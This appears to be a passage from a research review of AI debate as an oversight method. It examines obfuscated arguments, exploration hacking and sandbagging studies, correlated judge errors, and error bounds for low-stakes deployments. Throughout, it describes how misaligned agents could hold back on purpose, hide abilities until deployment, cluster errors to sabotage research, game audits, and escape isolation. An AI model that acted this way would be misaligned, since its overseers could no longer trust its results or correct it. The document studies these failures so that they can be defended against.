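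All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared many of the debaters' views. It tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of who was arguing, and did so in 84.5% of judgements when the debaters spoke simultaneously. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it usually preferred the ones that went against the debater's own beliefs and rated them clearer and more relevant.

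The questions had no agreed answers, so nobody could say that a conclusion was false or measure the judge's accuracy. Also, unlike a debater who makes an obfuscated argument, one who argues against its own view may know exactly which of its claims it rejects, and its opponent can attack that claim.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced competitive debate with a joint search for the answer. Over up to five turns, two models that disagree look for the central point in dispute, examine the evidence, and may change their answers. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were much weaker models, which answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly without help.

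The judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with the collaborative method. They were right 49.2% of the time with ordinary debate, in which each model had to keep defending its first answer, about the same as guessing between the two answers. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read two sets of arguments that the models had written independently.

The two models ended up agreeing on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge almost always accepted the answer they agreed on. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have occurred when the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. In each of these cases, one model had started with the right answer and given it up.

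Of the five studies, Jiang and colleagues' comes closest to showing false arguments whose flaws neither model found. But the model that gave up its answer came to accept the false one, whereas Bob in an obfuscated debate remains sure that Alice is wrong. Jiang and colleagues don't establish whether the flaws were infeasible to find or the models just failed to find them. They also assume that both models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a similar problem for their method and for debate. A debate-based safety case can't make that assumption, because it is meant to show that training has produced an honest model.

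### What judge accuracy can hide

Average accuracy can rise even if obfuscated arguments win every time. Suppose a judge without help answers 70% of a thousand test questions correctly, and 50 of the questions allow an obfuscated argument. If debate raises accuracy to 80% on the other 950 questions and Alice wins with a false answer on all 50, overall accuracy still rises to 76%. A researcher who saw only the averages would correctly report that debate helps, but training a model this way would teach it that false answers win on questions that allow obfuscated arguments.

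The evidence is even weaker if obfuscated arguments lead to draws. A judge who can't decide but has to pick a side will be right about half the time by luck, so some of these debates count as successes. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, but these runs did no better than training without a critic. They then used a game in which the judge had to decide.

On a test with mostly false claims, a judge could also score well by distrusting every complicated argument, honest or not. Elasky and colleagues' measure partly protects against this because it counts right and wrong answers equally, but it doesn't show whether the judge rejects short and long correct arguments at the same rate.

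Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. When a judge accepts a false answer, Bob may have explained the flaw badly, the judge may have ignored a good explanation, or Bob may have missed a flaw that a more careful reader would have noticed. The argument may also have been obfuscated. Researchers can use an answer key to confirm that the verdict was wrong, but not to determine which of these happened.

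Finally, most of these debaters had no training that would lead them to look for obfuscated arguments. Three of the studies gave existing models instructions and either word limits or a fixed number of turns, and a fourth, by Elasky and colleagues, also did no training. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, but Alice's whole argument had to fit into one visible solution, and bluffing was often enough for Bob. In 2020, people deliberately looked for ways to defeat an honest opponent in a recursive debate. None of the later studies repeated that attempt with AI debaters, so the absence of reported obfuscation in them is weak evidence about whether it would succeed.

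### Datasets and trials aimed at obfuscation

A search of research preprints found no dataset built to elicit obfuscated arguments and no trial of prover-estimator debate with language models. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, so it may have missed unpublished or informal work.

The closest dataset found is *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of difficult questions with correct solutions and flawed ones, with notes explaining the flaws. Researchers can use these notes to check whether a debater found the real error or won by criticizing something harmless, which they couldn't tell from wins and losses alone. *FindTheFlaws* lists obfuscated arguments among the pressures that could lead debaters to use questionable reasoning as questions become harder.

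People have already found the errors annotated in the dataset, so it is a good test of whether debaters can find such errors, but a poor test of obfuscation. A debater who misses an annotated error might have found it with more effort. To show that an argument was obfuscated, a researcher would also need evidence that neither debater could feasibly have found its flaw.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains people's ratings of arguments and critiques on philosophical and other conceptual questions. It describes obfuscated arguments as at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere. Ratings can show which critiques people find convincing, but on many philosophical questions nobody can confirm that an argument is flawed. The physics arguments from 2020 would be more useful because the problems have right answers. A commenter asked Barnes and Christiano to release the questions,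 arguments and counterclaims as a dataset, but they do not appear to have done so.

Elasky and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and both studies by Carro and colleagues cite the prover-estimator protocol, but none runs it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who co-invented the protocol, also co-wrote the debate-training study, but that study used a single critique in place of Bob's probabilities. It therefore remains untested whether a language model can learn to play Bob's part in the way that the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires.

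## Evidence that training finds the honest strategy

A proof that honesty wins at equilibrium does not apply to a model that never reaches the equilibrium. For prover-estimator debate, there is no direct evidence yet that ordinary training gets there. Buhl and colleagues cover this problem with their first key claim, C2.1, which they support in three steps:

- **C3.1:** an efficient pair of debaters exists at an approximate global equilibrium.
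- **C3.2:** training has converged to a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater.
- **C3.3:** this local equilibrium is an approximate global one, where large changes would not help much either.

### The evidence for each step

Buhl and colleagues want a proof to support C3.1 (E4.1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since supplied much of it by proving that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but they did not show how to build one.

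The evidence for C3.2 is that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable (E4.2). A developer could easily collect this evidence, but it is weak because reward also levels off when training gets stuck or when a model avoids a better strategy, and a false paper with a hidden flaw also looks reasonable.

The argument depends mostly on C3.3, which has three parts. The first is that training could find the equilibrium in a realistic time (C4.1). Buhl and colleagues cite a result that a computer can quickly find the equilibrium of a game small enough to write out as a table of strategies and payoffs (E5.1). They call this weak evidence because nobody could write out such a table for language models. One defeater is that a model may recognise correct answers through learned shortcuts, and turning these into step-by-step arguments might require enormous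 argument trees.

The second part is that exploration hacking is the main thing that could keep training from reaching the global equilibrium (C4.2). Buhl and colleagues call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence slot, E5.2, blank. Training might instead get stuck at a mediocre strategy, and they have no good evidence against that. A model might also manipulate how training changes its weights, though they think a system that is only slightly superhuman could not do this. UK AISI adds that learning theory can show when training gets close to the best solution, but only for convex problems, which have no suboptimal local minima. Training a neural network is not a convex problem.

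The third part is that the model is not exploration hacking (C4.3). The evidence for this would be the missing exploration guarantee (E5.3).

### What an exploration guarantee has to rule out

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above their average. Suppose Bob would raise a certain winning objection in only one debate in a million. In 100,000 training debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never raises it and so training never reinforces it.

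*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines the behaviour by two conditions. On some share of the training tasks, the model almost never does what the developer wants, and it is able to do it. Success on a slightly reworded question, or after a small change to the model's weights, is a sign of that ability. If Bob cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, he meets only the first condition.

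In some forms of exploration hacking, reward stays flat or levels off too early. In another, the model earns nearly the highest possible reward through behaviour the developer did not want. An exploration guarantee would not detect that form, because the model is not giving up any reward. This would be harmless during training if only correct answers earned the highest reward. But if obfuscated arguments earn as much reward as honest ones, Alice can choose either without losing reward.

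The guarantee also has to rule out very small gains in reward. In the theorem for prover-estimator debate, the allowance for imperfect training is 2ε times the reward an honest Alice can secure. With the earlier example's reward of 1/64 and a tolerance ε of 0.1%, that is about 0.00003 points per debate. If the rewards of single debates have a standard deviation of half a point, a developer would have to average about 260 million debates to reduce the statistical error to that size. Accepting wrong answers on 5% of questions instead of 0.5% reduces the number of debates to about 2.6 million. A gain that looks negligible on a training chart may therefore be large enough to invalidate the error bound.

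### The proposed methods

Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for exploration guarantees and strongly expect that the solution will require new ways of looking inside models.

**Sampling a trusted model.** A developer takes many answers from a model it has good reason to trust, probably a weaker one, and keeps the best. If this model finds a winning objection in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts will include at least one about 95% of the time. If a stronger Bob does worse on the same debates, he is probably earning less reward than he could. But he could match the trusted model while holding back every objection that only he can find. Neither model finds a winning objection to an obfuscated argument. The judge's scores also determine which answer counts as best, and Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained against an AI judge learns to fool it.

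Predicting the returns to exploration means using a separate model to estimate how much more reward debaters could get from strategies they have not tried. The model could learn from earlier training runs in which a debater found a better strategy late. But if a better strategy existed and no debater in the earlier runs found it, the model would learn that nothing was left to find. Even a correct prediction can mislead if the remaining reward would come from obfuscation.

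The developer can test Alice by holding her fixed while continuing to train Bob. An honest Alice with good arguments should keep her reward however much Bob improves, so if it falls, she was relying on a weak opponent. The developer has to check the level of her reward as well as its trend, because an Alice who holds back could have a low reward that stays low. Bob may also avoid the same objections in the test that he avoided in training. A different model in Bob's role might raise them, but it might also lack Alice's knowledge, which Bob needs for the soundness proof to apply.

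Researchers would use interpretability to try to explain formally, from the model's internal workings, why its reward stopped rising, and whether it reached equilibrium or failed to explore. This could in principle distinguish a Bob who cannot find a flaw from one who has found it but does not report it, which a reward curve cannot do. UK AISI says it is unclear whether the most popular interpretability approach will scale to advanced models. An explanation that covers almost everything a model does could also miss an ability that it almost never uses.

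**Perturbation analysis** draws on singular learning theory, which studies how the structure of a network's weights relates to what it learns. The developer looks for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. If a few examples of some objection would greatly improve Bob's results, he probably already had the ability to make it and was not using it. The method could miss a strategy that Bob would have to build up over many steps. It could also flag data that would teach Alice to obfuscate, which the developer would have to recognise was not an improvement.

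Researchers deliberately train a model to hold back, then look for techniques that make it explore. If a technique works on many such models, it may work on the real one. This assumes that a model that came to hold back on its own would be no harder to correct than one trained to do it.

### Experiments on resisting training

Jang and colleagues built test models of this kind by training a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, to do badly on certain biology or programming tasks. Some versions did badly on these tasks every time, and others only in contexts they recognised. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the lost performance.

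The attempt largely failed on the models trained most thoroughly to hold back. It worked on a more weakly trained version, and mostly worked on models that had only been told to underperform. Several of the resistant models still performed well in other contexts, and some kept improving there, so they had not lost the ability to learn. In a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others, reinforcement learning had mostly recovered hidden abilities, but those models imitated a weaker model rather than following a deliberate plan.

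Jang and colleagues' countermeasures worked well. A second AI system could tell the resistant models from less capable ones, even from their outputs alone. Adding a little random noise to the trained weights temporarily improved the suppressed performance. Training the models to imitate good answers restored it quickly, because imitation does not depend on which actions the model explores. Imitation is hard to use in debate, because teaching Bob this way requires examples of good objections, and nobody has any for an obfuscated argument. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker models or easier tasks, but they have not tested whether this works when no better examples exist.

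These models were also easy to detect because they wrote out their plans before answering. The researchers used one family of models and one reinforcement learning algorithm. They also taught the resistance directly, so the results show that it is possible but not that it would arise by itself. Leading models from several companies rarely reasoned about avoiding training when they knew only that they were in training. Some did so more often when given more information and encouragement. Many considered how training would affect them but did not then underperform.

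By contrast, *Propensities Please* (2026) found that the open model Kimi K2.6 held back on 43% of data-analysis questions when a note stated that high scores would count as a sign of danger, and on none without the note. This was a single evaluation in which the model had no training pressure to resist, but it suggests that at least one current model will act on a motive to hold back when the motive is spelled out.

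In Jang and colleagues' experiments, resistance was harder on tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions, because partial successes gave training something to reinforce. Like a multiple-choice question, a debate that ends only in a win or a loss has no partial successes. Prover-estimator debate gives graded rewards, which may help, though no experiment has compared the two forms of debate.

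### Holding back in a debate

The only study found that tests this in debate is *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate*, which Brown, Kirch and colleagues published in September 2026 with a companion post on theory. They tried to create debaters that persistently underperformed on only some topics. One experiment isolated the judge's effect, and the other came closer to full debate training, in which the model learns by debating itself.

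The underperformance survived training even though, as Brown and colleagues report in the companion post, the debaters often failed to hold back, lost reward and changed their behaviour in response to training. Normally, what a model learns on one set of questions helps it on similar ones. But when these models were trying to hold back on health questions, improvement on those questions stopped carrying over to the others, and vice versa. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting, and they could produce it with a prompt alone.

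This is a serious problem for C3.2. Suppose 1% of training debates are about hidden triggers, and nothing a model learns in the other 99% carries over. Then only 1% of the run helps the model learn to debate questions about triggers. Its average reward could level off long before it learned to debate them honestly, and the developer would take this as a sign of convergence.

Brown and colleagues also found that the behaviour lasted longer with noisy judges and with more rounds of debate. Recursive debate needs many rounds, and its judges are people or models of people. Brown and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which extra rounds made debate less accurate even though nobody had told the models to hold back.

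The companion post divides the removal of an unwanted behaviour into five stages. For training to stop Bob from keeping quiet about a certain kind of flaw, it must include arguments with that flaw, Bob must sometimes mention the flaw, mentioning it must change his reward, the reward must change his policy, and the change must carry over to other debates. If any stage fails, the habit survives, even if Bob is not trying to preserve it. Obfuscated arguments make the second stage fail because Bob can't find the flaw to mention it.

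A developer could use questions with known answers to check whether a model is holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model could evade this check by performing well wherever it suspects that it is in training, such as on tasks with easily checked answers, and holding back elsewhere. Success in trial debates on mathematics would then be weak evidence of how the model performs in debates on open research questions.

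*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says it is highly uncertain how hard deliberate underperformance is to prevent. It predicts that training will stop it easily in some domains and offers little hope for others, but says careful countermeasures would substantially reduce the risk. The research in Buhl and colleagues' sketch probably belongs among the harder domains, because people cannot reliably grade it.

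### Learning from the judge's verdicts

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier theory mostly ignored how debaters learn. In its model, the debaters, Alice and Bob, do not know in advance how the judge decides. In each round, Alice answers a yes-or-no question, she and Bob exchange arguments, and both see the verdict but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often Alice answers wrongly.

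In one of their examples, the question is the same in every round, and Alice can use one of two arguments. If she uses the good one, the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the bad one, the judge adopts Bob's reply. Alice starts with a random answer and argument, repeats them while she wins, and tries another combination when she loses. If Bob always contradicts her, she loses an average of 1.5 rounds and then answers correctly in every later round. If he always agrees with her, she has at least a one-in-four chance of settling on the wrong answer and winning with it every time.

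Alice's reward does not reveal the error. But Bob loses every round, and he could win by contradicting her once. If he ever did, ordinary training would reinforce the behavior, so the false answer persists only if he never contradicts her.

Lechner and colleagues use the example to argue that Bob should minimise his regret, meaning the losses he could have avoided, and not his losses in the worst case. A perfect Alice would beat him every time, so every strategy has the same worst case. They then prove that

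wrong answers ≤ Alice's losses + Bob's avoidable losses.

One debater loses each round, and Alice is never wrong when Bob could not have avoided losing. So whenever she is wrong, either she lost the round or Bob lost one he could have won.

An exploration guarantee would ideally show that both terms are small. But a loss counts as avoidable if any reply would have won, even one that was very hard to find. Bob's avoidable losses therefore include those where he could not refute an obfuscated argument as well as those where he chose to ignore an ordinary flaw. A developer can count Alice's losses directly, but needs the correct answers, or a stronger debater in Bob's role, to count Bob's avoidable losses.

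Two earlier papers, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2024) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025), give stronger support for C4.1 than the result about small games. Lechner and colleagues explain that in both papers, the debaters' average play approaches an equilibrium even when there are too many arguments to list. But the debaters have a subroutine that searches the arguments for them, and against an obfuscated argument, that subroutine would have to find the flaw.

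Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret are wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. This is weak evidence against competitive debate, because the regret standard allows Alice to keep guessing on a question after the judge has revealed its answer. An Alice who remembered the verdict would also meet that standard. The cooperating debaters also both want the correct answer, which a safety case cannot assume.

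Their results on mistaken judges are more worrying. In one example, debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If a third of the verdicts are corrupted in a particular way, the debaters learn nothing and are wrong half the time. In general, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of corrupted verdicts times a measure of how hard the judge's rule is to learn. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore produce debaters who are wrong much more often.

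### How the two gaps interact

Whether obfuscation pays depends on the game, and whether the model explores depends on training. The safety case needs a good answer to both.

| | The model explores fully | The model holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Obfuscated arguments pay** | Alice discovers them, and training reinforces them | Training transcripts may contain none, although Alice could make them |
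| **Obfuscated arguments do not pay** | Training finds the honest strategy, as the sketch requires | Honesty would earn more, but training may not find it; Bob may let ordinary flaws pass |

Developers have to fix the protocol before they improve exploration. If the protocol rewards obfuscation, better exploration could turn an honest but undertrained model into a skilled obfuscator.

A debater can hide its ability to obfuscate by not using it until deployment. Suppose Alice knows how to obfuscate an argument about a hidden trigger but never does so in training. Even a perfect check of every training transcript would find no obfuscation, so it couldn't show whether she has the ability. If she then wins with such an argument in deployment, online training reinforces the obfuscation.

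When Bob holds back, an ordinary flaw can look obfuscated. The developer sees that a false claim won and that Bob raised no useful objection, and may blame the protocol when the cause is Bob's behaviour. The developer may also make the opposite mistake and keep training Bob when he is already doing his best. If another model finds the flaw with similar effort, the argument was probably not obfuscated. If it finds nothing, the argument may be obfuscated, or Bob may still have held back.

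The protocol by Li and colleagues removes part of this problem, because Bob draws subclaims at random and has no objections to withhold. Alice still has to learn honesty from a weak reward signal. Even when the sensitivity is only 4 and there are five rounds, she could get within 0.1% of the maximum reward without ever telling the truth.

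## Whether a low-stakes deployment can tolerate obfuscated errors

Buhl and colleagues accept that the system will still give some wrong answers even if the debate protocol rewards honesty and training finds the honest strategy. Their fourth key claim, C1.2, is that the deployment can tolerate these errors because the agent cannot make enough of them to cause a disaster. This is plausible if errors occur independently, but much weaker if they cluster, as errors from obfuscated arguments may well do.

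### The low-stakes condition

Christiano formalizes the condition in *Low stakes alignment*. A system makes T decisions in a row. R (ρ in Christiano's notation) is the most damage any single decision can do if the system behaves well afterwards. The latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. The system can therefore do at most about Rk of damage before retraining, and the deployment is low-stakes if Rk is small compared with the total value at stake.

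The goal is for the system to do almost as well as an aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most

O(Rk√T).

The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The shortfall grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If k is 10, the total is about 1,000R after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1R per decision. After a million decisions, it is about 10,000R, or 0.01R per decision.

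If a low-stakes system keeps training during deployment, developers don't have to anticipate every situation. When the questions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it learns from the new cases before the total loss grows large. Standard proofs bound this loss only for convex problems. For neural networks, Christiano relies on an informal argument that the system will do about as well as the best model that training could find.

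His bound also assumes a perfect objective, which means that training scores every decision by its true value. Debate doesn't provide that, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term in a footnote:

O(Rk√T + Rε′T).

Here ε′ is the error rate at the end of training, which a developer would take from a result like the theorem for prover-estimator debate. The first term is the cost of learning, and the second is the cost of errors that training never removes. If k is 10 and ε′ is 0.5%, the two terms compare as follows, leaving out the constants:

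| Decisions | Cost of learning | Cost of lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000R | 50R |
| 4 million | 20,000R | 20,000R |
| 100 million | 100,000R | 500,000R |

In a long deployment, the lasting errors dominate. Retraining twice as often would halve the first term but wouldn't change the second term, which covers the lasting errors. False answers that win through obfuscation belong in the second term, so if there are more of them than the developer's proof allows, the true ε′ is higher than the calculated value.

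### Errors that online training leaves in place

In the sketch, developers keep using debate to evaluate the agent's actions during deployment and retrain the model on the results every k steps. Suppose staff start asking about a new type of model and the agent uses an unsuitable test on it. Debate exposes the mistake, training penalizes it, and the agent does better on the next batch. For this to work, developers have to retrain often enough and update every copy of the model. They also have to decide what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues leave open.

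But if the agent wins a debate with an obfuscated argument, training reinforces the false answer, and a shorter latency only makes this happen sooner.

The developer might still learn of the error from its consequences, for example if a model that the agent declared free of hidden triggers later writes insecure code for a customer. But Christiano notes that feedback on some decisions may not arrive for years. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a particular problem for alignment research. In most fields, later experiments correct earlier mistakes, but a mistaken conclusion that an AI system is safe might come to light only after its developer has deployed it.

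### Counting bad actions

The agent works in isolated runs of about twelve hours, and staff reset the datacentre after each one. Buhl and colleagues claim that effective research sabotage would require at least Z bad actions (C3.6) and that the agent can't take that many in one run (C3.7). They would support the first claim with threat modelling and the second with a calculation. They give no value for Z, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

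Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.5%, and Z is 20. The agent then makes an average of five errors per run. If each action independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of 20 or more errors in a run is about three in ten million.

The average alone guarantees far less. If a quarter of the runs contained 20 errors each and the rest contained none, the average would still be five and the error rate 0.5%. The share can't be higher than a quarter, because the average would then exceed five. A developer who wanted a one-in-a-million chance without assuming anything about how errors cluster would need an error rate of 0.000002%.

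Obfuscation may also reduce Z. To fake an experiment, an agent might have to invent data, alter the logs and write a paper to match, and a debate could catch any of these actions. An obfuscated argument can consist of true steps apart from one. The results depend heavily on how many bad actions are enough:

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance with the same average |
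|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 in 10 million | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 100% |

Most errors would not help anyone sabotage research, so the table overstates the danger from an agent that makes honest mistakes. But Buhl and colleagues deliberately count every error as if it did the most harm it could, because the developer can't tell which errors the debates miss or what those errors would do.

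### Why obfuscated errors may cluster

Each run is about one question, and some questions are much more open to obfuscation than others. An agent investigating whether a model has a hidden trigger may have to defend dozens of claims that something is absent, while an agent comparing the speed of two programs may not have to defend any. Most obfuscated errors would then occur in runs of the first kind.

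Steps within a run also depend on one another. If the agent wrongly decides early on that a test would reveal any trigger, and nobody can show that the test is inadequate, every later action that relies on it may also be wrong. A model with harmful goals could save its errors for the runs where they mattered most.

Errors can cluster even if the model isn't trying to make them cluster. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al.), a later paper that shares three of its four authors with the sketch, sets deliberate sabotage aside. It argues that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make similar mistakes, and reviewers share biases of their own.

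In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning it is not pursuing a hidden goal. All ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they depend on the shared theory so completely that either all are misleading or none are, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence that is correlated like this.

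Resetting the datacentre deletes files and notes, but the next run starts with the same model. That model can make the same mistake again, so the runs aren't independent.

### Ten debates about one paper

Papers that leave the datacentre get a stricter check. Developers train a version of the model to assess papers on questions such as whether they contain untrue claims and are informative about the original question. This checker debates each paper n times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

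If each debate misses a given flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others, ten debates all miss it about six times in a million. But some flaws are harder to find than others. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this kind of variation by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing a check. The more these chances vary, the more repeated checks on the same answer agree.

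| Cause of the misses | False papers that pass 1 debate | 3 debates | 10 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.3) | 30% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| The argument itself | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the middle row, ten debates let through about 3,000 times as many false papers as the independent calculation predicts. The early debates remove the papers whose flaws are easy to find, so most of the papers that reach the later debates are likely to pass. The first debate catches 70% of the false papers, but the tenth catches only about 14% of those that reach it. Ten more debates would reduce the share that passes from 1.8% to about 0.6%.

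The bottom row shows the extreme case of obfuscation. Debaters always find the flaw in 70% of the false papers and never in the other 30%, so repeating a debate doesn't help. A developer who saw only a 30% miss rate in single debates couldn't tell which row applied.

Repetition can even make the accepted papers less reliable. If a debate wrongly rejects a sound paper 5% of the time, requiring papers to pass ten independent debates rejects about 40% of sound ones. Han shows that if a smaller share of correct answers than wrong ones pass a check almost every time, enough checks will eventually remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. This could happen if honest but fragile papers sometimes failed while obfuscated ones nearly always passed. Han's single-author study tested the theory only on synthetic data, so it doesn't establish how often repeated checks fail this way.

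Measurements on real models suggest that shared errors are common. Han cites a study by Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of their own errors, though they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. The sketch's checker is a version of the model that wrote the paper, so it may have a similar weakness. However, a debate opponent is rewarded for finding flaws, unlike a model doing an ordinary self-check.

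Using models from several companies doesn't remove the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges, made from five open models with two kinds of prompt each, provided about as much information as 3.5 judges with independent errors. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two earlier papers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

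In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models shared few errors with weaker open models. A panel of both had about twice as much independent information as the leading models alone. But weak models are unlikely to find a flaw that strong ones miss, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three leading models' vote.

These experiments tested judges comparing short answers, rather than debaters examining research. The problem is probably worse for obfuscated arguments, because the flaw is hard for any model with similar computing power to find. Han recommends making checks less alike by changing the type of model, the medium or the source of evidence. Only changing the source of evidence is likely to help with obfuscation. For example, staff could test the paper's conclusion with a new experiment that doesn't rely on its argument.

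### Defences and admitted weaknesses

The main safeguard in the calculation is that it counts every error as a worst case. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is as badly misaligned as its training allows, although they could have argued that debates catch the most serious errors. This assumption accounts for the severity of each error, but not for how errors cluster. They let the error rate be a probability distribution instead of a single number, so a developer could enter a high rate for some runs and a low one for others. But the developer would have to know where obfuscated errors occur to choose those rates.

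The setting also limits the damage in other ways. Excluding value judgements avoids questions where people are more likely to be biased, and resets limit how many actions the agent can coordinate. Keeping the datacentre offline makes it harder for the agent to escape or do harm with malicious code, but it protects less against a paper with false claims, because staff take the paper out themselves.

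The sketch lists four defeaters for this part of the argument:

- **Growing ability:** online training may teach the agent to do the same harm with fewer bad actions, so Z may fall during deployment.
- **Misleading but true statements:** these could harm research over a long period without counting as errors in any debate.
- **Broken procedures:** staff may not follow the protocol, so the developer might need regular outside verification. The agent might also disable online training.
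- **Coordination across runs:** the agent might interfere with the resets, or several runs might act in concert without communicating because they are copies of the same model.

Coordination between runs matters because it lets their errors add up. Ten linked runs contain 10,000 actions and, on average, 50 errors. If Z is 20, the agent will almost certainly make at least 20 errors, even if they are independent.

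In the forum discussion, one of the writers from UK AISI said the sketch gave too little emphasis to the possibility that the set-up won't hold. An agent might persuade staff to relax it, or might tamper with online training inside the datacentre. The writer still expected a period in which other safeguards could deal with these problems while debate caught subtler sabotage.

### Making harmful choices hard to coordinate

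*Unexploitable search*, by Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, proposes a partial remedy for work that is true but misleading. Many research tasks have several good answers, and a misaligned agent can choose among them to serve a hidden aim. Each answer earns full reward, so ordinary training doesn't discourage this.

They would like the agent to choose at random among equally good answers. Developers could simply reward variety, but an agent can satisfy that by changing the names of variables in its code. Pfau and Irving suggest a game instead:

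1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some outputs as evil.
2. Alice, who hasn't seen the rule, produces an output.
3. If the rule does not label her output as evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores as well and that the rule doesn't label as evil.

Alice can't predict the rule, so she does best by spreading her choices. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one close to it with a similar score. Under this assumption, and with unlimited computing power, at least half of Alice's outputs are good at equilibrium. They present this result as a weak first goal and say it is unclear how well the game works with realistic limits on computation.

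A commenter objected that Bob could also use the reverse of each rule, and so make an otherwise well-behaved Alice harmful half the time. The commenter saw no way to reduce this from half the time to almost never, and preferred to train the agent to stay close to what a careful human would do. One of the proposal's authors replied that Bob would do best with narrow rules, which would make it hard for Alice to pursue the same hidden goal across many questions. The author added that learning from human examples would limit the agent to human ability and require a steady supply of human work.

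The game might make clustered errors less dangerous. Twenty errors that all serve one hidden aim may be enough for sabotage, but if they are split evenly among ten aims, only two serve each. The game does not correct false answers, however, and choosing at random between "yes" and "no" is useless when the question is whether a model has a hidden trigger. Pfau and Irving also take the visible reward as given, and an obfuscated paper can earn a high reward.

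One test they would find convincing is to train a model to write code with security flaws and then train it on the game. If its rate of flaws returned to normal reasonably quickly, they would be fairly confident in the method.

### How companies used research agents in 2026

The agent in the sketch would handle questions that take a person five to fifteen days. By the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies relied heavily on agents, but the agents often needed human help with much shorter tasks. OpenAI said that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention more than half the time. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that agents finished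 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

Companies were therefore using less capable agents than the sketch describes, and people stepped in often, but the conditions were looser. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take part in staff chats. By August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff in that position can't serve as a second check for errors that debates miss.

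Isolation has also failed in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests that were meant to be closed off. None of these tests took place in an offline datacentre like the one in the sketch, but they show that a developer can't assume a system is isolated just because it intended it to be.

Even if every run stays isolated, the chance of at least one successful sabotage grows with the number of runs. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing successful sabotage, a company that does 1,000 independent runs a year has about a 63% chance of at least one success that year.

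### High-stakes deployments

In a high-stakes deployment, a single decision can do unacceptable damage. R is then so large that Rk can't be small, however often developers retrain, and Z is 1. Over 1,000 actions, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion per action to keep the chance of a disaster to one in a million. A model that behaved well in training in order to act differently later would need only one opportunity to cause a disaster.

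One of Buhl and colleagues' two early ideas for extending the argument is to apply the debate check before the agent acts. The agent would propose many actions, and the developer would let it carry out only those that passed. Buhl and colleagues expect this to help keep the error rate from drifting, but not to be enough to make a single error tolerable. It also helps least with obfuscation, because a harmful action with an obfuscated justification would pass the check.

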